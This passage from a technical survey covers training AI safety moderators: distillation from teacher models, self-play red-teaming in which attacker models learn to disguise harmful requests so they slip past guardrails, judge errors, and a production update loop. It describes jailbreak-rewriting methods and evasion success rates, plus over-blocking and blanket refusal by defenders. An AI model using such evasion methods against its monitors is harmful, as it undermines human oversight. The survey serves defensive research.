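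A teacher large enough to correct the moderator is usually too expensive to run on every request, so the operator has to choose which ones to send. Suppose the teacher can check 10,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 daily requests, and the moderator misses 100 attacks a day. A random sample of 10,000 would contain one missed attack on average. If detection methods can pick out 8,000 requests that include 80 of the missed attacks, the operator can send all of those and fill the other 2,000 places with random traffic. The random requests will contain almost no attacks, but without ordinary requests to learn from, the student could learn to flag anything unusual.

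An earlier paper, *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2024), puts small classifiers in front of a large language model. The classifiers answer what they can and pass on the rest, and the large model's answers become their training data. On four streamed benchmarks, including one for hate-speech detection, this roughly matched the large model's accuracy and cut inference costs by up to 90%. This is close to what a one-token moderator would need, but a small model can't be relied on to pass on harmful inputs that it confidently misses, so a moderator would still need other ways to choose what the teacher checks.

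The teacher also has to return probabilities, which rules out services that return only text. A label requires only a few probabilities. A rationale requires one for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and the vocabulary may have over 100,000 tokens, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues used only the 50 tokens with the highest student probability at each position and grouped the rest together. The teacher can score a rationale faster than it can write one, because it can process a finished text in one pass.

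The two models may also split text into different tokens. Shang and colleagues distilled their teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student from another family. The attack success rate after maths training was 11.57% when they first matched up the pieces of text, and 23.58% when they paired tokens by position alone, which was worse than ordinary safety training without distillation (18.74%).

### CLaaS, a working loop for a different task

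*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects data, trains and reloads continuously. One GPU runs the model and another trains it. The system stores each new conversation, along with a score for how well the model did, in a replay buffer of up to 512 examples. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, training begins on random batches of 32. Training changes only a small LoRA adapter, and the system loads the new weights into the running server. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation takes 30 to 60, so training doesn't delay the service.

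Fallah and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter assistant several rules to follow in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), such as never revealing a code word. An attacker model had up to three attempts to make the assistant break a rule and changed its approach after each failure. A short program checked every reply. The researchers ran this task only in the laboratory, and it was not a moderation task.

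In this method, called self-distillation, the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student rather than a stronger model. The copy also received the checking program's feedback, which showed whether the student's attempt had worked, so it could give better probabilities than the student could without that feedback.

The assistant went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. At the end, it resisted 75.2% of attacks across all five groups, compared with 27.2% for the original model. A model that kept past feedback in its prompt, with no change to its weights, resisted 24.1%. The 75.2% includes scenarios the assistant had trained on, so its average of 61.2% on groups it hadn't reached yet is a better guide to how well it resists new attacks.

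The assistant also showed less forgetting. Its score on an earlier group ended an average of 4.2 points below its best, compared with 8.9 points for the model that kept feedback in its prompt. Two reinforcement-learning methods in the same system lost 5.4 and 8.3 points. On-policy training may cause less forgetting because it changes the model's behaviour less. However, all five groups were random samples of the same kind of task, so this was a mild test of forgetting. A moderation model has to keep detecting attack families that differ much more from one another.

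Reusing examples also raised the final score, from 45.3% when the system discarded each example after one update to 75.2% when it kept examples for up to 50 updates. Old examples come from an earlier version of the model, so they gradually stop being on-policy. One of the reinforcement-learning methods collapsed at 50 updates, while self-distillation continued to improve.

A moderator could use the same machinery, but without its most useful part, the automatic check. A program can check whether a reply contains a code word, but no program can reliably decide whether a disguised request is harmful, so that judgement would have to come from the teacher or from people. The reported scores all measure resistance to attack, so they don't show whether the assistant became less useful on ordinary requests. The equivalent for a moderator would be more false positives. The published algorithm doesn't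 test the model between training and reloading, so it wouldn't stop a bad update from reaching every user.

### When the teacher is wrong

Because attacks are rare, even a teacher that seldom errs can supply many wrong "unsafe" corrections, just as human reviewers can.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a second source of information to decide when to trust the teacher. They identify two ways a teacher can do harm. It may give a low probability to a correct answer that the student reached by a different route, or a high probability to a wrong one. Their method, reward-gated distillation, checks whether each student answer is correct and keeps it for training only if

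- the answer is correct and L_T > L_S, or
- the answer is wrong and L_T < L_S,

where L_T and L_S are the total log-probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that answer. Applied to a one-token moderator, with invented numbers, the rule works like this:

| Request | Student's verdict | Student's probability | Teacher's probability of the same verdict | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
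| Harmless role-play | Safe (correct) | 0.70 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Harmless role-play | Safe (correct) | 0.70 | 0.20 | No |
| Disguised malware request | Safe (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Disguised malware request | Safe (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.95 | No |

The second row prevents the student from unlearning a correct verdict, and the fourth prevents it from becoming more confident in a mistake. On six mathematics, coding and instruction-following benchmarks, the student averaged 46.9% with the gate and 44.0% without it. The share of tokens that passed the gate fell from about 90% to 70% during training.

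The gate needs the correct answer for every example, which is easy to get in mathematics but takes a lot of work in moderation. If the operator has the correct verdict for a one-token moderator, it can train the moderator on that verdict directly. This also uses the examples in the fourth row, which the gate only discards. Gating is probably more useful for a moderator that writes rationales, because a reviewer can supply the verdict and the teacher can guide the wording that leads to it.

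### Verdicts the student rarely gives

On-policy training covers only what the student generates. If the student labels a new kind of attack "safe" 98% of the time, it will generate an explanation for "unsafe" about once in 50 attempts, so the teacher has few chances to improve those explanations.

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PlanGuard*, dealt with this problem in a moderator for robots. It checks a whole plan for physical danger, such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside the stove. The model gives its verdict first and its reason second. Chen and colleagues trained a student of 0.8 billion parameters in three stages:

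1. Ordinary training on 13,692 labelled plans raised average F1 from 64.38% to 78.96%.
2. On-policy distillation with reverse KL, from a 27-billion-parameter teacher that had trained on the same plans, raised it to 81.47%.
3. A final stage of training on complete answers raised it to 82.25%.

In the third stage, they compared the student's probabilities for the correct and incorrect verdicts on each plan. They trained the student on its own answer if it already favoured the correct verdict, and on a complete answer from the teacher if it still favoured the incorrect one. The student therefore got full examples of verdicts it rarely gave.

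The teacher wrote these answers without seeing the correct verdict, so some may repeat the error. A moderation team could discard any that don't match a human label. This stage added only 0.78 points in a laboratory test on 1,992 plans, but the method addresses the weakness shown in the reverse-KL calculation above, where a confident miss had little effect on training.

The second stage also raised F1 by 2.5 points in the one-token case, even though the student gives its verdict there before writing anything else. Most of that gain probably came from the larger teacher's probabilities and not from the student's own text, although learning to write better reasons may have helped indirectly.

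### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student can also match its teacher more and more closely while its real accuracy gets worse. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. The teacher only approximates the right answers, and a student that trains for long enough can start to copy its errors.

The experiment used three language models: an oracle that defined what counted as correct, a teacher trained to imitate the oracle, and a student trained to imitate the teacher. It tracked the student's distance from both other models. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, it kept moving closer to the teacher but began to move away from the oracle. Generating new answers during training largely prevented this, mainly because the data was more diverse.

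Current traffic should help a moderator for the same reason, provided it is varied. Training on a thousand near-copies of one jailbreak template is almost like training on a fixed dataset, and so is reusing a replay buffer for too many updates. New data also won't correct a mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

A moderation team has no oracle, but it can keep a set of human-labelled examples out of training and use them to measure, after each update, how often the student agrees with the teacher and how often it agrees with the human labels. If agreement with the teacher rises while agreement with the human labels falls, the team should stop training on that teacher's corrections and check the examples where the teacher and the human labels disagree.

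## Training against an attacker that also learns (self-adversarial evolution)

A teacher can correct a moderator only on inputs the moderator receives. Self-adversarial evolution also creates inputs, using an attack generator that improves along with the moderator. Researchers have studied this in the laboratory, and much of their work trains the protected assistant instead of a separate moderator.

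### Three ways to set up the contest

A single model can play both attacker and defender. In Self-RedTeam (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*), an assistant writes attacks and then answers them. This trains the assistant, and there is no separate moderator. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds replay of past experience to self-play and reports better results than training on fixed sets of attacks. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds an evaluator as a third role. Both papers also aim to make the assistant safer.

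Other methods train the attacker and the defender as separate models. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In Lifelong Safety Alignment, an attacker model trains on records of successful jailbreaks, and a defender trains on the attacker's prompts. In MAGIC, the attacker and defender take turns training with reinforcement learning. The defender in both is the assistant. SEAS, another self-play method, also updates the assistant, according to Ming and colleagues. The defender can also be a moderator. DuoGuard, which Liu and colleagues mention, trains an attack generator and a safety classifier together.

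A moderator can also train against a growing archive of attack strategies. The attacker is an ordinary language model whose weights stay fixed, and it improves as the archive improves. DARWIN works this way, as does the system in *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), where the moderator checks an AI agent's actions. *WARD* (2026) describes a similar loop for agents that use websites. Its attacker keeps a memory and searches for attacks that get past the current moderator, a validator discards the invalid ones, and the moderator trains on the rest.

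Qi and colleagues argue for training a moderator because safety training can make an assistant less useful and protects only that assistant, while one moderator can protect several assistants. But the best-known theoretical argument for self-adversarial training is about assistants, and it is harder to apply to moderators than it might seem.

### Self-RedTeam and its guarantee

Each round of Self-RedTeam starts with a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful seed to make the harm less obvious, or a harmless seed to make it look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The same model then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether it was a refusal.

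The defender gains a reward for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains another reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the reverse. If both rewards are worth 1, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Response | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
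| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Because some seeds are harmless, the defender can't win every round by refusing, and it does better by telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On models that already had safety training, self-play cut attack success rates by 95% in the best case. It also produced 17.8% more diverse attacks than an attacker trained against a frozen defender. That attacker kept repeating a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

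The theoretical guarantee concerns a simpler version of the game:

min over π_A, max over π_D, of the mean of r(a, d)

Here π_A and π_D are the output policies of the attacker and the defender, a is the attacker's prompt, d is the defender's response, and r is the judge's score, from −1 to 1. The attacker is trained to lower the score and the defender to raise it. The theorem assumes that a refusal always scores exactly 0. Under that assumption, at any Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe.

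The reasoning takes three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. At equilibrium its average score must therefore be at least 0, or it would switch to refusing.
2. Suppose the defender's response to some prompt scored below 0. The attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below 0, so it would have a reason to change.
3. An equilibrium leaves neither player a reason to change, so no such prompt exists.

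The proof is sound, but it applies to a real system only if training reaches the equilibrium, the judge's scores are right, and the trained attacker can write any prompt that a real attacker might send.

Even if all of that holds, the assistant may be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that a defender that always refuses can be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer would score above 0, refusing scores as well as any other response, and the attacker can't push the score any lower. A defender that is both safe and as helpful as possible can also be part of an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Self-RedTeam's actual training includes extra rewards partly to discourage blanket refusal.

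A moderator has no equivalent of the safe refusal in step 1, because no single verdict is right for both harmful and harmless requests. If false positives aren't penalized, the moderator can win the game by flagging everything. If they are, it may have no option that guarantees a score of 0, and attacks can still succeed at equilibrium.

### Cycling

Training may also never settle at an equilibrium. Suppose there are two attack families, A and B, and the moderator is too small to cover both at once and trains only on the latest attack. When it covers A, the attacker sends B. The moderator then switches to B, and the attacker goes back to A. This cycle repeats forever, and every attack succeeds.

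A moderator that trains on all past attacks behaves differently. Suppose it can divide its limited capacity, so that it catches A with probability c and B with probability 1 − c. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right verdict. If the archive holds m attacks from A and n from B, the total loss is

−m ln c − n ln(1 − c)

This is lowest at c = m/(m + n), so the moderator divides its coverage in the same proportions as the archive. In the next table, both moderators have already trained on one attack from A. The attacker always sends an attack from the family that the moderator covers less well, or from A if there is a tie.

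| Attack | Latest-only moderator covers | Attacker sends | Chance of success | Archive-trained moderator's chance of catching A / B | Attacker sends | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 100% | 100% / 0% | B | 100% |
| 2 | B | A | 100% | 50% / 50% | A | 50% |
| 3 | A | B | 100% | 67% / 33% | B | 67% |
| 4 | B | A | 100% | 50% / 50% | A | 50% |
| 5 | A | B | 100% | 60% / 40% | B | 60% |

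The swings get smaller as the archive grows. At attack 101, the chance of success is 50.5%. Keeping old attacks stops the cycle, but the equilibrium is an even split, where half of all attacks succeed, because this moderator doesn't have the capacity to do better.

A real moderator can learn many attack families, so it won't cycle this neatly. But *FORK* (2026) found signs of the same problem. The experiment alternated four attacker updates with four guardrail updates, then tested every attacker against every guardrail. The second attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the second guardrail. Against the third, it was the strongest attacker, so it succeeded at least 39.1% of the time. The guardrail had become worse at stopping an older attacker after further training. The test used only the 65 pairs from training, so the difference is about five cases.

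The attackers in *FORK* were also still improving when the experiment ended, although each of the last three updates gained only 1.6 to 4.7 points. Liu and colleagues accept that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice. Their theorem therefore gives reason to expect training to push a model toward safety, but it doesn't guarantee that any released model is safe.

### Errors by the judge

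Self-play trains the attacker and the defender to optimise the judge's verdicts. If the judge misses a certain kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for attacks of that kind, and the defender learns nothing from them. If the judge labels harmless answers as harmful, the attacker will learn to provoke those answers because they are an easy source of reward.

Rewriting can also remove the harmful part of a request. If most requests that get past the moderator are harmless for this reason, even a judge that rarely errs will mislabel many of them as attacks, as happens with labels for rare attacks in live traffic. The moderator then learns to flag harmless requests.

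*ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, measured how often judges agree. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each used a five-point scale, from firm refusal to full compliance, to score 112 responses to attacks. Pairs of judges agreed 41% to 60% of the time. This low agreement is less of a problem for training a moderator than it sounds, because most disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm or soft, and all three judges agreed on the four successful jailbreaks. The study covered only 15 conversations.

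Qi and colleagues found more stable results when they replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of the same recorded attacks, with no attack success rate moving by more than two points. However, judges can produce similar rates while disagreeing about individual attacks, and both may make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found near-chance accuracy on hard cases, which is a reason not to treat agreement between judges as proof that they are right.

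A program can check some labels directly. Shang and colleagues work with rules such as a $500 limit on transfers, which a program can check by comparing the amount with the limit. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to label their examples, and its labels differed from the program's on 191 (6%) of the 3,036 examples that the program could decide. Claude labelled 180 (16%) of the 1,095 violations found by the program as compliant. Nobody has resolved all of these disagreements, so the program may be wrong on some of them. A program can't check labels this way for disguised requests for malware or self-harm instructions.

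*Peer Pressure* (2026) uses one classifier to judge jailbreak attacks during training and a different one for evaluation. An attacker that has learned to exploit the training classifier should score lower in evaluation, unless both classifiers share the weakness.

### Limits of the trained attacker

Step 2 of the proof lets the attacker switch to any prompt, but Self-RedTeam's attacker has much less freedom. It rewrites a given seed prompt, is rewarded for keeping the prompt as harmful or harmless as it was, and is penalized if its output drifts too far from that of a reference model. Even a perfect equilibrium would therefore cover only the attacks this attacker can produce.

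La Malfa and colleagues argue that playing both roles with the same weights weakens the attacker further. For a prompt a and a response d, the combined update moves the weights in the direction

r(a, d) × [∇ log π(d | a) − ∇ log π(a)]

The first term in the brackets changes how the model defends, and the second changes how it attacks. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely. The model therefore learns to stop writing prompts it can already handle. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful response less likely, and both changes affect the same weights. La Malfa and colleagues use the term self-consistency for the result, in which the model's attacks and defences adapt to each other without the attacks getting much stronger.

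This argument explains how the two roles can interfere, but not how much they do. A separately trained attacker also stops using attacks that fail. La Malfa and colleagues therefore built an alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the base model and gives each role its own LoRA adapter. They compared it with Self-RedTeam on 100 harmful requests, using GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Attack success (%) | 3B model | 7B model |
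|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the original model | 18 | 9 |
| Separate-adapter attacker against the original model | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam attacker against separate-adapter defender | 6 | 6 |
| Separate-adapter attacker against Self-RedTeam defender | 17 | 18 |

The attackers with their own adapters were clearly stronger, but their attacks were also much longer, averaging 233 tokens compared with 59 for the 3B model. The training also differed, since Self-RedTeam updated all of its weights while the alternative trained only adapters. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

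The effect of separate adapters on the defender also shrank as model size increased. On adversarial prompts from the WildGuard test, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time against the 3B Self-RedTeam model and 12.2% against the separate-adapter version. At 7B, the rates were 17.8% and 16.9%, and at 14B, Self-RedTeam did slightly better, at 11.6% compared with 13.1%. Separating the roles is probably worthwhile for small models, and moderators are usually small, but these experiments trained assistants rather than moderators.

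Separate models don't remove the limit on what the attacker can express. Qi and colleagues ran their own attacker against the released defenders from MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment, which had trained against attackers that also learned. Their attacker was allowed 60 attempts per request and succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three MAGIC models and on 92% against the Lifelong Safety Alignment model. Qi and colleagues developed a competing method, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in testing.

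### DARWIN-Guard

DARWIN trains a moderator called DARWIN-Guard, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The attacker has a pool of strategies, S, and a table of preferences, T, for choosing the next strategy after one fails. In round t, the attacker and the moderator update as follows:

Attacker: A(t+1) = (S(t) ∪ ΔS(t), Update(T(t), F(t)))

Moderator: θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of L(θ; Attack(A(t+1), G(t)))

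ΔS(t) is the set of new strategies, and F(t) is the feedback from earlier attempts. G(t) is the current moderator, with weights θ. The attacker updates first, then generates examples against the current moderator. The moderator then trains on these examples, starting from its previous weights, which helps it keep what it has learned.

New strategies come from public sources and from recombining or revising strategies already in the pool. The system discards candidates that are too similar to existing strategies, tests the rest on a small assistant, and keeps those that reach an 80% success rate. The pool grew from 50 strategies to 200 in the experiments.

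The generator has up to 20 attempts to disguise each request so that the moderator gets it wrong. If none works, the system keeps the last one. The moderator then trains on the disguised request x̃ and the raw request x:

L(θ) = mean of CE(G(x̃), y) + λ · mean of CE(G(x), y)

CE is cross-entropy, y is the correct label, and λ is 1, so both versions have equal weight. Suppose the moderator gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 for a plain malware request and 0.10 for the disguised version. The loss is −ln 0.10 − ln 0.95, or about 2.35, and nearly all of it comes from the disguised version. If the moderator later started to miss the plain request, the loss on that request would rise.

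Each disguised prompt keeps the label of the original request, so no judge has to decide from scratch whether it is harmful. A 31-billion-parameter model filters the rewrites, checking only that each one still asks for the same thing and deserves the same label. This is easier than judging harm from scratch, but the model can still make mistakes.

DARWIN's generator also disguises harmless requests to get the moderator to flag them, and the moderator trains on these requests with the label "safe". Each round contains 25 harmful and 225 harmless disguised requests, plus the 250 originals, so nine in ten examples are harmless. The 20 rounds total 10,000 examples.

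Qi and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out these examples. PIQA contains everyday questions about physical tasks, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests that a moderator could easily mistake for harmful ones.

| Share of harmless requests passed (%) | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| DARWIN-Guard | 98.8 | 80.0 |
| Harmless requests without disguises | 81.5 | 59.0 |
| No harmless requests in training | 58.2 | 25.0 |

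Recall rose in both reduced versions because they flagged more requests, both harmful and harmless. A team that looked only at recall would have chosen the moderator that blocks 75% of the harmless JBB-Benign requests. Even the full version blocks 20% of them, although it passes nearly all ordinary questions.

To test whether the attacker needs to keep learning, Qi and colleagues trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples. They measured average recall on nine sets of harmful prompts.

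| Training | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6 |
| New attacks each round from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3 |
| New attacks each round from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5 |
| Growing pool, without feedback from the current moderator | 91.7 |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0 |

Qwen3Guard scored 84.7% before any of this training, so training on the fixed set of attacks alone produced about half of the total gain. Generating new attacks from the same 200 strategies added 2.9 points, and full DARWIN added another 2.5. Growing the pool without feedback did slightly worse than keeping it fixed at 200. In this test, choosing strategies in response to the moderator's current weaknesses therefore seems to have mattered more than simply adding strategies.

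These differences are modest, and the training settings list only one random seed, so repeated runs might reorder versions with similar results. The comparison also measures only recall. The versions without harmless training examples gained recall by flagging more, so some of DARWIN's advantage over the other four could come from stricter moderation.

### A growing archive against a frozen one

*AgentPolicyForge* is a better check on this because it reports both kinds of error. An attacker writes requests meant to lead an AI agent to break a rule, such as a limit on transfers. The agent, which hasn't seen the rule, proposes an action, and the moderator decides whether to allow it. In each training round, the system runs the proposed actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. It then trains the moderator on equal numbers of violations and permitted actions, including saved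 examples from earlier rounds.

The attacker's weights never change. It starts with an archive of 18 strategies and adds new ones that pass a test in the training environments. Most of the additions had to produce attacks that got past the moderator when attacks from the old archive didn't. After ten rounds, the archive held 25 strategies. Shang and colleagues also repeated the training with the archive fixed at the original 18 strategies, using the same starting model and budget.

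| After ten rounds (%) | Attack success, familiar scenario groups | Harmless requests blocked | Attack success, new scenario groups | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.63 | 3.55 | 17.11 | 1.97 |
| Frozen archive | 10.84 | 6.73 | 9.21 | 5.92 |
| Growing archive | 8.22 | 7.48 | 7.89 | 5.92 |

On familiar scenario groups, attack success fell by 11.4 points, and training with the frozen archive alone accounts for 8.8 of them. The growing archive lowered it by the other 2.6 points but blocked harmless requests slightly more often. On new groups, the growing archive lowered attack success by 1.3 points more than the frozen one, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from a 3.3-point improvement to none.

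The advantage also depends on whether a request for verification counts as a block. The moderator can block an action or ask for verification, and the main results count only blocks as stopping an attack. On familiar groups, the growing-archive moderator blocked 15 attacks that the frozen-archive moderator did not, but the frozen-archive moderator had already marked 13 of them for verification. When Shang and colleagues counted verification requests as blocks, the frozen-archive moderator did slightly better, with attack success of 2.80% compared with 2.99%. The growing archive seems to have made the moderator more willing to block actions it already found suspicious, without teaching it to recognise many new ones.

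The breakdown by rule type supports the same conclusion. The additions that were required to produce new successful attacks concerned time limits and access to other people's records. But on familiar groups, the model missed 14 fewer violations, eight of which involved protected account numbers. Shang and colleagues accept that they can't trace the gains to particular strategies, and they ran each condition only once.

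DARWIN's pool quadrupled while *AgentPolicyForge*'s grew by seven strategies, so its weaker result may partly reflect a smaller change in the attacker. Still, a team that wants to try self-adversarial evolution should first train against a fixed archive with new examples each round, which is simpler and produced most of the gain in both experiments. In *AgentPolicyForge*, the share of harmless requests blocked roughly doubled on familiar groups, even with balanced training data, and repeated updates could make this over-blocking worse.

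### Whether generated attacks resemble real ones

The main objection to training on generated attacks is that they may differ from real ones. A generator learns to produce whatever gets past the current moderator and satisfies the filter. Real attackers also want the assistant's answer to be useful, copy prompts from each other, and use languages and contexts that a generator may never try. A moderator could therefore get very good at stopping the generator's attacks without improving much in deployment.

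A defence that recognises one attack may miss variants of it. Ming and colleagues make this criticism of systems that store past attacks and look them up when a request comes in. Training a moderator on a technique from the archive might teach it more than a lookup does, but doesn't ensure that it will recognise every variant.

Qi and colleagues tested DARWIN-Guard on attack families held out of both the attacker's development and the moderator's training. They grouped strategies by how the attacks work rather than how they are worded, and removed near-duplicates with a similarity filter and manual review. The test used 30 strategies and 100 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the moderator saved when the strategy pool held 50 strategies, and 26% of the time against the one saved when it held 200. Without feedback from the current moderator, the success rate fell only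 to 38%. With the pool fixed at 50 strategies, it was 49%.

If DARWIN-Guard had only memorised the training attacker's methods, it shouldn't have improved this much on attacks that work in other ways, which answers one version of the objection. The 12-point gap between the versions with and without feedback is also larger than the gap in average recall, which suggests that training against an attacker that responds to the moderator helps most with unfamiliar attacks.

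But the researchers chose the held-out families, and the system generated the test prompts itself, so those prompts may share a style with the training attacks even when the technique differs. The techniques were also unseen only in DARWIN's own training, and Qwen3Guard's earlier training may have included some of them. The test set was fixed, so 26% isn't an estimate of what a persistent attacker who adapts to the moderator would achieve. The test contained no harmless requests disguised in the same unfamiliar ways, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from flagging strange-looking text.

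There is some evidence from human-written prompts. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild, recall rose from 80.4% for Qwen3Guard to 95.2% for DARWIN-Guard. However, these prompts are public and may overlap with the strategies DARWIN collects from public sources. When Qi and colleagues removed the attacker's outside material, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 52.0%, the largest drop from removing any one component. A generator that learns only by attacking the moderator would probably miss much of what real attackers know.

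The held-out families also contain no new harms, because DARWIN starts from requests already labelled harmful. A stronger test would use attacks that first appeared in live traffic after training ended, and harmless requests from the same period.

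## A full update loop in production

Sangfor starts from attacks that have already got past its moderator, so it needs to guess less about what real attackers will try. Since April 2026, it has updated the moderator mainly with a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). Ming and colleagues describe six update rounds, and the fourth, on gambling, is a good example of the whole loop.

The moderator has 1.7 billion parameters. It labels a conversation harmful or harmless in its first output token, then adds a category and a short justification. Sangfor trained the first version, v0, on about 200,000 records. The gambling round started from v3, which had learned to detect three other threats since v0 but scored an F1 of only 60% on gambling.

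### The evidence package

After a customer reports the gambling requests, the blue team confirms the failure and prepares an evidence package with examples and a description of the harm.

The gambling description lists four kinds of harmful text: coaching in betting strategy, practical help such as calculating odds, help with cheating, and encouragement to gamble. It defines text as harmful if it advances gambling, and harmless if it studies, reports on or discourages gambling, even if it uses the same vocabulary. Every later step relies on this distinction, so it probably matters more than the examples. The human check also makes the loop harder to poison.

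### Writing and checking the examples

Language models then write about 4,000 training examples in Chinese and English, with roughly 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones in each language. The models imitate the blue team's examples but vary the game and the framing, for instance by replacing Texas hold'em with baccarat. Sangfor uses GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 together, because a single model refuses some of these writing tasks and produces less variety. DeepSeek-V4 also writes the justification for each label.

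The harmless examples are all closely related to gambling. If they were about cooking, the moderator could separate harmful from harmless examples by topic, and would then block anti-gambling advice. The test set includes a harmful request to say which of two staking systems is more "scientific" for a dice game. The moderator has to distinguish requests like this from questions about the mathematics of betting.

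Sangfor builds the data differently for a new jailbreak. A model derives rewriting rules from the blue team's examples and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. The rules for classical Chinese change the register, replace explicit terms with allusions, add a literary frame and vary the surface wording. The system discards any rewritten request that could pass for a real historical discussion, because the "harmful" label may no longer be right. Most of the harmless examples are ordinary requests rewritten in the same form.

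A second agent checks the results, using two sets of instructions it derives from the blue team's boundary. It looks for academic or anti-gambling text wrongly labelled harmful, and for betting guides presented as neutral analysis and wrongly labelled harmless. It also checks the batch as a whole, for example whether a new jailbreak appears in all ten of Sangfor's harm categories. Examples that fail go back for repair.

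One description guides both the writing and the checking, so a mistake in the blue team's boundary could pass every check.

### Why the errors lean one way

On a new threat, a moderation model tends to make mostly one kind of mistake, either missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones. Sangfor's v0 missed most harmful gambling requests because it had never learned to treat them as harmful. On role-play, its main mistake was flagging harmless requests.

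Most of the gambling examples that the moderator gets wrong are harmful, so training it on its mistakes may teach it to block the whole topic.

SESG runs the deployed moderator eight times on each new example. An example is hard if the moderator gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 80% or less, and the rest are easy. The system keeps every hard example, then adds some easy ones for each label:

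examples kept for label y = H_y + ρ_y × H_y

Here H_y is the number of hard examples with that label. The rate ρ_y is 0.5 for the label the moderator handles better and 0.25 for the other. If there aren't enough easy examples, the system takes all of them.

The published totals for gambling imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG would then keep 1,520 + 380 = 1,900 harmful examples and 560 + 280 = 840 harmless ones, for the reported total of 2,740. Ming and colleagues compared this mixture with three others.

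| Training data for gambling | New examples | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | – | 42.58 | 17.79 | 52.42 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.92 | 8.77 | 90.06 |
| Easy examples added at reversed rates | 2,980 | 96.64 | 8.02 | 94.00 |
| Easy examples added at SESG's rates | 2,740 | 98.88 | 1.50 | 98.61 |
| The full batch | 4,000 | 96.92 | 2.01 | 97.32 |

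The reversed rates add more easy examples in total, but most of them are harmful, and the false positive rate is barely better than with hard examples alone. SESG's rates double the easy harmless examples from about 140 to 280, and false positives fall from 32 to 6 of the 399 harmless test cases. That is a large effect for 140 more examples, and some of it may be chance, because Ming and colleagues report only one score per mixture.

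The full batch does nearly as well as SESG's mixture on gambling and equally well on role-play (98.46% compared with 98.44%). The main benefit of rebalancing is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round because Sangfor retrains on all the data it has kept. Rebalancing doesn't clearly make the moderator more accurate than training on the full batch.

The role-play results also seem to contain an error. The reported F1 for hard examples alone is 89.37%, the same as the recall. Given the reported false positive rate of 3.11% and the test set size, F1 should be about 93.6%. Leaving out the easy examples would then lower F1 on role-play by about 5 points, not the 9 that the published figures give.

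### Training and the release rule

Each version starts from the original Qwen3 base model and trains on the data kept from every round so far. DARWIN, by contrast, continues from the previous moderator's weights. Starting again takes more computation, but a bad round leaves nothing behind in the weights, and Sangfor can discard it by going back to the previous version. (An overview formula in the paper has training start from the deployed model, but the detailed method and the training settings both give the base model.)

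The system then tests the new version and chooses the next step by its F1 scores:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, it generates new data.
- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, it releases the version.
- In all other cases, it repairs the version with reinforcement learning and tests it again.

A threat that fails twice goes to the blue team.

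The gambling version scored 98.61%, and its scores on earlier threats fell by at most 0.33 points, so it became v4 without repair. Only the rounds on classical Chinese and role-play needed the repair step.

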